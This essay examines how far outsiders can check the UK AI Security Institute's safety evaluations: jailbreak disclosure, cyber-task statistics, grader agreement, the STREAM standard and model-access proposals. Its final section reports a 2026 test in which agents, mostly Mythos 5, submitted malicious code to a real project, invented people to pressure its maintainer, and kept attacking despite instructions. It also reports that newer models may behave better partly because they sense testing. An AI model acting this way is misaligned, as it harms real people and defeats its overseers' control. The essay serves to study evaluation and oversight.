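Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish the flaw. Publishing lets users know they need to install the fix, and knowing that the flaw will be published pushes slow makers to act. *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by the institute and the NCSC, considers how far this practice could be adapted to AI safeguards.

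Anthropic's account followed the custom in part. The company described several flaws after dealing with them, but it chose what to disclose and gave only general descriptions. Under its rule, the institute has no deadline for publishing a flaw itself, so a developer that is slow to make repairs faces less pressure than a software company might.

AI flaws should be easier to publish in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can repair the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for users to update. But a repair may block one form of an attack and miss another, and the same method may work on a competitor's model. The attack that the institute developed against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet still worked on most requests after the upgrade. Developers of open-weight models can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

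The custom suits dangerous knowledge even less. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens or add a filter, but the answers the model would have given remain just as dangerous to publish.

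## What outsiders can and cannot check

The government founded the institute partly because outsiders couldn't verify AI companies' safety tests. Outsiders also can't rerun the institute's private tasks or see the answers it marked as correct.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) made this criticism more generally in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, arguing that many reports on dangerous capabilities give too little information about how evaluators ran the tests and how the results led to the conclusions. This makes the claims less credible and harder to replicate. Most of their examples came from companies, but they put state institutes' reports in the same category and cited one by the AI Security Institute. The MPs and analysts who criticised Britain's voluntary system in 2026 were worried instead about the institute's access to models.

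McCaslin and colleagues could have taken their criticism further. Outsiders cannot distinguish a task withheld because it is dangerous from one that is too easy, badly written or broken. Perhaps nobody can check the institute's work the way it checks the companies'. People also tend to trust a government score more than a company's, so an undetected mistake could mislead more of them.

A defender can argue that the institute has no model to sell, so it has less reason than a company to make one look good. A developer will also object if a test exaggerates its model's dangers, but it has little reason to object if the test misses them.

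### A gap of one task

Secrecy matters more for some claims than for others. In their 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI said the new version solved 36% of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level cyber tasks and the old version solved 29%. Those percentages must mean five tasks and four tasks, respectively.

A reader can also work out the uncertainty, because the report gives the formula for the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A task scores 1 if the model solved it in any of ten attempts and 0 otherwise. With five successes in 14, the standard deviation is √(0.357 × 0.643), or about 0.48. Dividing by √14 gives about 0.13. The new model's score is therefore 36% with a standard error of 13 points, and the gap between the versions is only seven points. That gap is too small to show that the upgrade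 made the model better at such tasks, and UK AISI described the two versions as broadly similar at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Both versions attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more informative. UK AISI published a little of the data needed for this. It named four tasks that the new version solved and the old one failed, and identified one of them, "SQL Injection 3", as needing apprentice-level skill. That task probably accounts for the whole gap. If it belonged one level lower, each version would have solved four of the remaining 13 tasks.

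Readers cannot check the difficulty ratings. The people who wrote or adapted the tasks proposed the levels, and an in-house researcher then adjusted them for consistency. The raters could also look at how human contestants had done on the 15 public competition tasks, but had no such record for the private tasks.

UK AISI also corrected some results by hand, counting runs as successes when the model found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. That was reasonable, but UK AISI did not say how many runs it corrected, and a single correction could create or remove a gap of one task.

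Outsiders can find some mistakes without any private material. The report states that 13 operating-system tasks overlap with "the 12" network tasks, which is impossible. Elsewhere it gives results for 22 network tasks, so "12" is probably a misprint.

The broader finding is much more reliable. The new version solved 26 of 29 tasks at the easiest level and five of 14 at the next, a difference far too large for one misrated task to explain.

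### What the published checks cover

Scores on public benchmarks are the easiest to check. In the same report, US AISI listed Sonnet's success rate on each of the 40 public Cybench challenges. The rates add up to 10.6, which gives the reported average of 26.5%. Anyone with access to the model could rerun the challenges, though the result might differ slightly because US AISI fixed bugs in some challenges and tested a pre-release version of the model. Reproducing the score would not show how good UK AISI's private tasks are.

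A public benchmark can also show whether an evaluator is testing a model at its full ability. Poor supporting software can make a capable model look harmless. In May 2024, AISI's agent software scored 25% on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. The best published system scored 32% and the next best 24%, so AISI's software was close to the best then available.

For the chemistry and biology questions in that post, another model marked the answers, and AISI reported how well it agreed with human markers. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

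κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The automated grader and the humans had a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the three possible grades (correct, partially correct and incorrect) had been equally common, a kappa of 0.52 would mean agreement on about 68% of answers and 0.8 would mean about 87%.

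The lower figure overstates the problem, because the disagreement was mainly over what counted as partially correct. In a separate test set, the grader marked as correct less than 1% of the answers that humans had judged incorrect. The share of fully correct answers is therefore more trustworthy than the share of partially correct ones. AISI said it had since improved the grader but gave no new kappa.

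For each combination of model, question set and attack in the Sonnet safeguards tests, UK AISI had people review at least 80 answers that the grader had marked as compliant. The reviewers agreed with the grader more than 95% of the time, or more than 90% for "Known Attack #1" on the new version. This check could show whether the grader overstated an attack's success, but not whether it missed successes, because the sample included only answers marked as compliant.

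Outsiders also have to trust the human marking. Two experts can agree on a wrong answer, and outsiders can't detect the error without seeing the questions.

#### The American rerun

The best check on a secret attack came from US AISI. UK AISI shared the prompt for "Known Attack #1", and US AISI tried it on public HarmBench requests under the name "Attack 1B". US AISI's own grader scored each answer from 1 (unhelpful) to 5 (exceptionally helpful).

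Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. Under each of the four attacks that US AISI tested, including the British one, at least half scored 4 or 5. The rerun confirmed that the British attack worked and showed that many of the answers were useful to the person asking, which UK AISI's compliance rate did not measure. UK AISI had instead checked whether the attack made the model worse at harmless graduate-level science questions, and found that accuracy barely changed, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

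US AISI published its grader's full instructions and a comparison of the grader's scores with staff scores on 50 answers. The grader gave the same score as staff on 32 answers and came within one point on 47. These figures probably overstate how closely the grader matches staff, because staff had adjusted it to match their scores on those same 50 answers. Even with the instructions, an outsider couldn't reproduce the grading exactly, because the grader was an unreleased version of Sonnet without the usual refusals.

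A second team with a different grader reached a similar conclusion, which is good evidence that the result was not due to a grading error by the UK institute. But the two institutes worked together and had access from the same developer, and the public has to trust both.

#### Tools and peer review

The institute has released some of its tools. Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, has been open source since 2024, so other researchers can look for faults in it. US AISI used Inspect for the Cybench tests. Researchers can also run the public part of AgentHarm and RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself. The institute released its Engineering Playbook in 2026.

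Outsiders cannot reproduce a score from a private test, and they may not be able to reproduce one from a test with a public name either. UK AISI tested Sonnet on a version of AgentHarm with different, overlapping categories and some unreleased questions, so someone who ran the public version could get a different result even if neither side made a mistake.

Peer review could have covered part of this gap. In May 2024, AISI said it was building an external advisory panel to review future publications alongside its research directors and government experts. It did not say who would sit on the panel or whether members would see the private questions. It is unclear whether AISI ever set up the panel. Reviewers with only a draft report could check its reasoning but would need the questions and transcripts to check the scores.

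### Proposals for closer scrutiny

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. It is a checklist of 28 criteria, and a report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for developers' reports but intended evaluators to use it too. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

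Under the standard, an evaluator can black out most of an example question if readers can still see how complex the task is. It can omit other sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party and the report includes that party's statement about them.

The table compares some of STREAM's criteria with the chemistry and biology results that AISI published in May 2024. STREAM appeared 15 months after those results, so AISI broke no rule.

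| STREAM criterion | AISI's May 2024 results |
| --- | --- |
| Number of questions | Yes, more than 600, with counts for each subject |
| Example question and answer | No |
| Exact model versions | No, only colours |
| Automated grader compared with humans | Yes |
| Model used as the grader | No |
| Description of the human experts | Partly: qualifications, tools and time limit |
| Scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability | No |

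The institute could fill most of these gaps safely. It could name the grader, state in advance what score would be worrying, or publish a heavily redacted question without helping anyone make a weapon. The Trends Report has some of the same gaps, and the 2024 joint reports contain no British biology results to assess.

A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied STREAM to three developers' reports but not to the institute's. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that a body such as an AI security institute could independently vouch for the details a company withholds. If STREAM were applied to the institute's own reports, another party would have to vouch for what the institute withholds, perhaps CAISI or a panel of researchers with security clearance.

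*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier stage, the access that companies give to outside evaluators, and proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can query a model, including versions without safety training, and receive basic information about its training and safeguards. At the middle level, they can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words. The highest level gives them full access to the model's internal workings and the company's complete test reports.

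All three levels of access allow at least 20 business days for testing, which the European Union's code of practice for AI companies treats as appropriate in most cases. Charnock and colleagues noted that the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute has had better access to information about safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cited the safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes as an example of middle-level access.

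A model that fails a test after a few days' work might pass once evaluators have had time to improve their prompts and software. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged this and warned that users would probably find ways to get more out of the model, but they described their time with it only as "a limited period". Publishing the number of days and the type of access would help readers judge a reassuring result without revealing anything hazardous.

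Charnock and colleagues argued that companies could manage the risk of leaks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms. Their proposal concerns companies' models, but the same methods could let a few vetted researchers inspect the institute's private tasks and say publicly whether the difficulty ratings and marking were sound. The public would still have to trust the researchers, but they would not be the people who wrote the tests.

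### The cyber test that went wrong

An institute that chooses what to publish could easily leave out its own mistakes. The July 2026 cyber test, in which agents acted against real people, was a serious mistake.

The institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, and the institute published its first account a week later. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

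The account openly describes the institute's part in this. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the unsanctioned behaviour, which began on 25 July, went unnoticed until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic three days later.

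Outsiders can partly check the numbers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The institute attributed both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to a single run, bringing the total to ten runs. The two organisations' counts agree, which is reassuring, but Anthropic was analysing the institute's test rather than running a separate experiment.

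In October, the institute's researchers published a longer analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had attacked. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, edited to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator answered the model's commands, so the model could not reach the real internet.

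Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues published the edited summary, with some redactions, and excerpts from the models' reasoning. They also listed 15 kinds of justification they considered invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Readers can judge whether that reasoning is invalid, but they can't tell how typical the excerpts are, because the researchers picked some of them for clarity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic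 offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, so few outsiders could repeat the experiment.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that awareness of being tested might partly explain the improvement in Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Readers also got to see both interpretations, which a single official report might have hidden.

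This account is much fuller than the ones the institute gives of most tests, and it names both companies' models. But it may not show how the institute would treat a failure that nobody else could see. The institute could hardly have kept this incident secret for long, because the malicious code was on a public website, and the maintainer and at least one other member of the public had already become suspicious. The institute also had to contact the people affected and GitHub, which hosted the project.

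Evidence of a less visible failure would have to come from the institute's own records. iTnews reported that the institute had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour. Outsiders can't repeat that search, so they depend on the institute to report what it finds.

For the July incident, at least, an outside body can check the institute's account against the transcripts. The institute and Anthropic had agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported, the institute was also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for its own review. The institute had used METR's tasks in its 2024 software tests, but METR had no part in running the July test.
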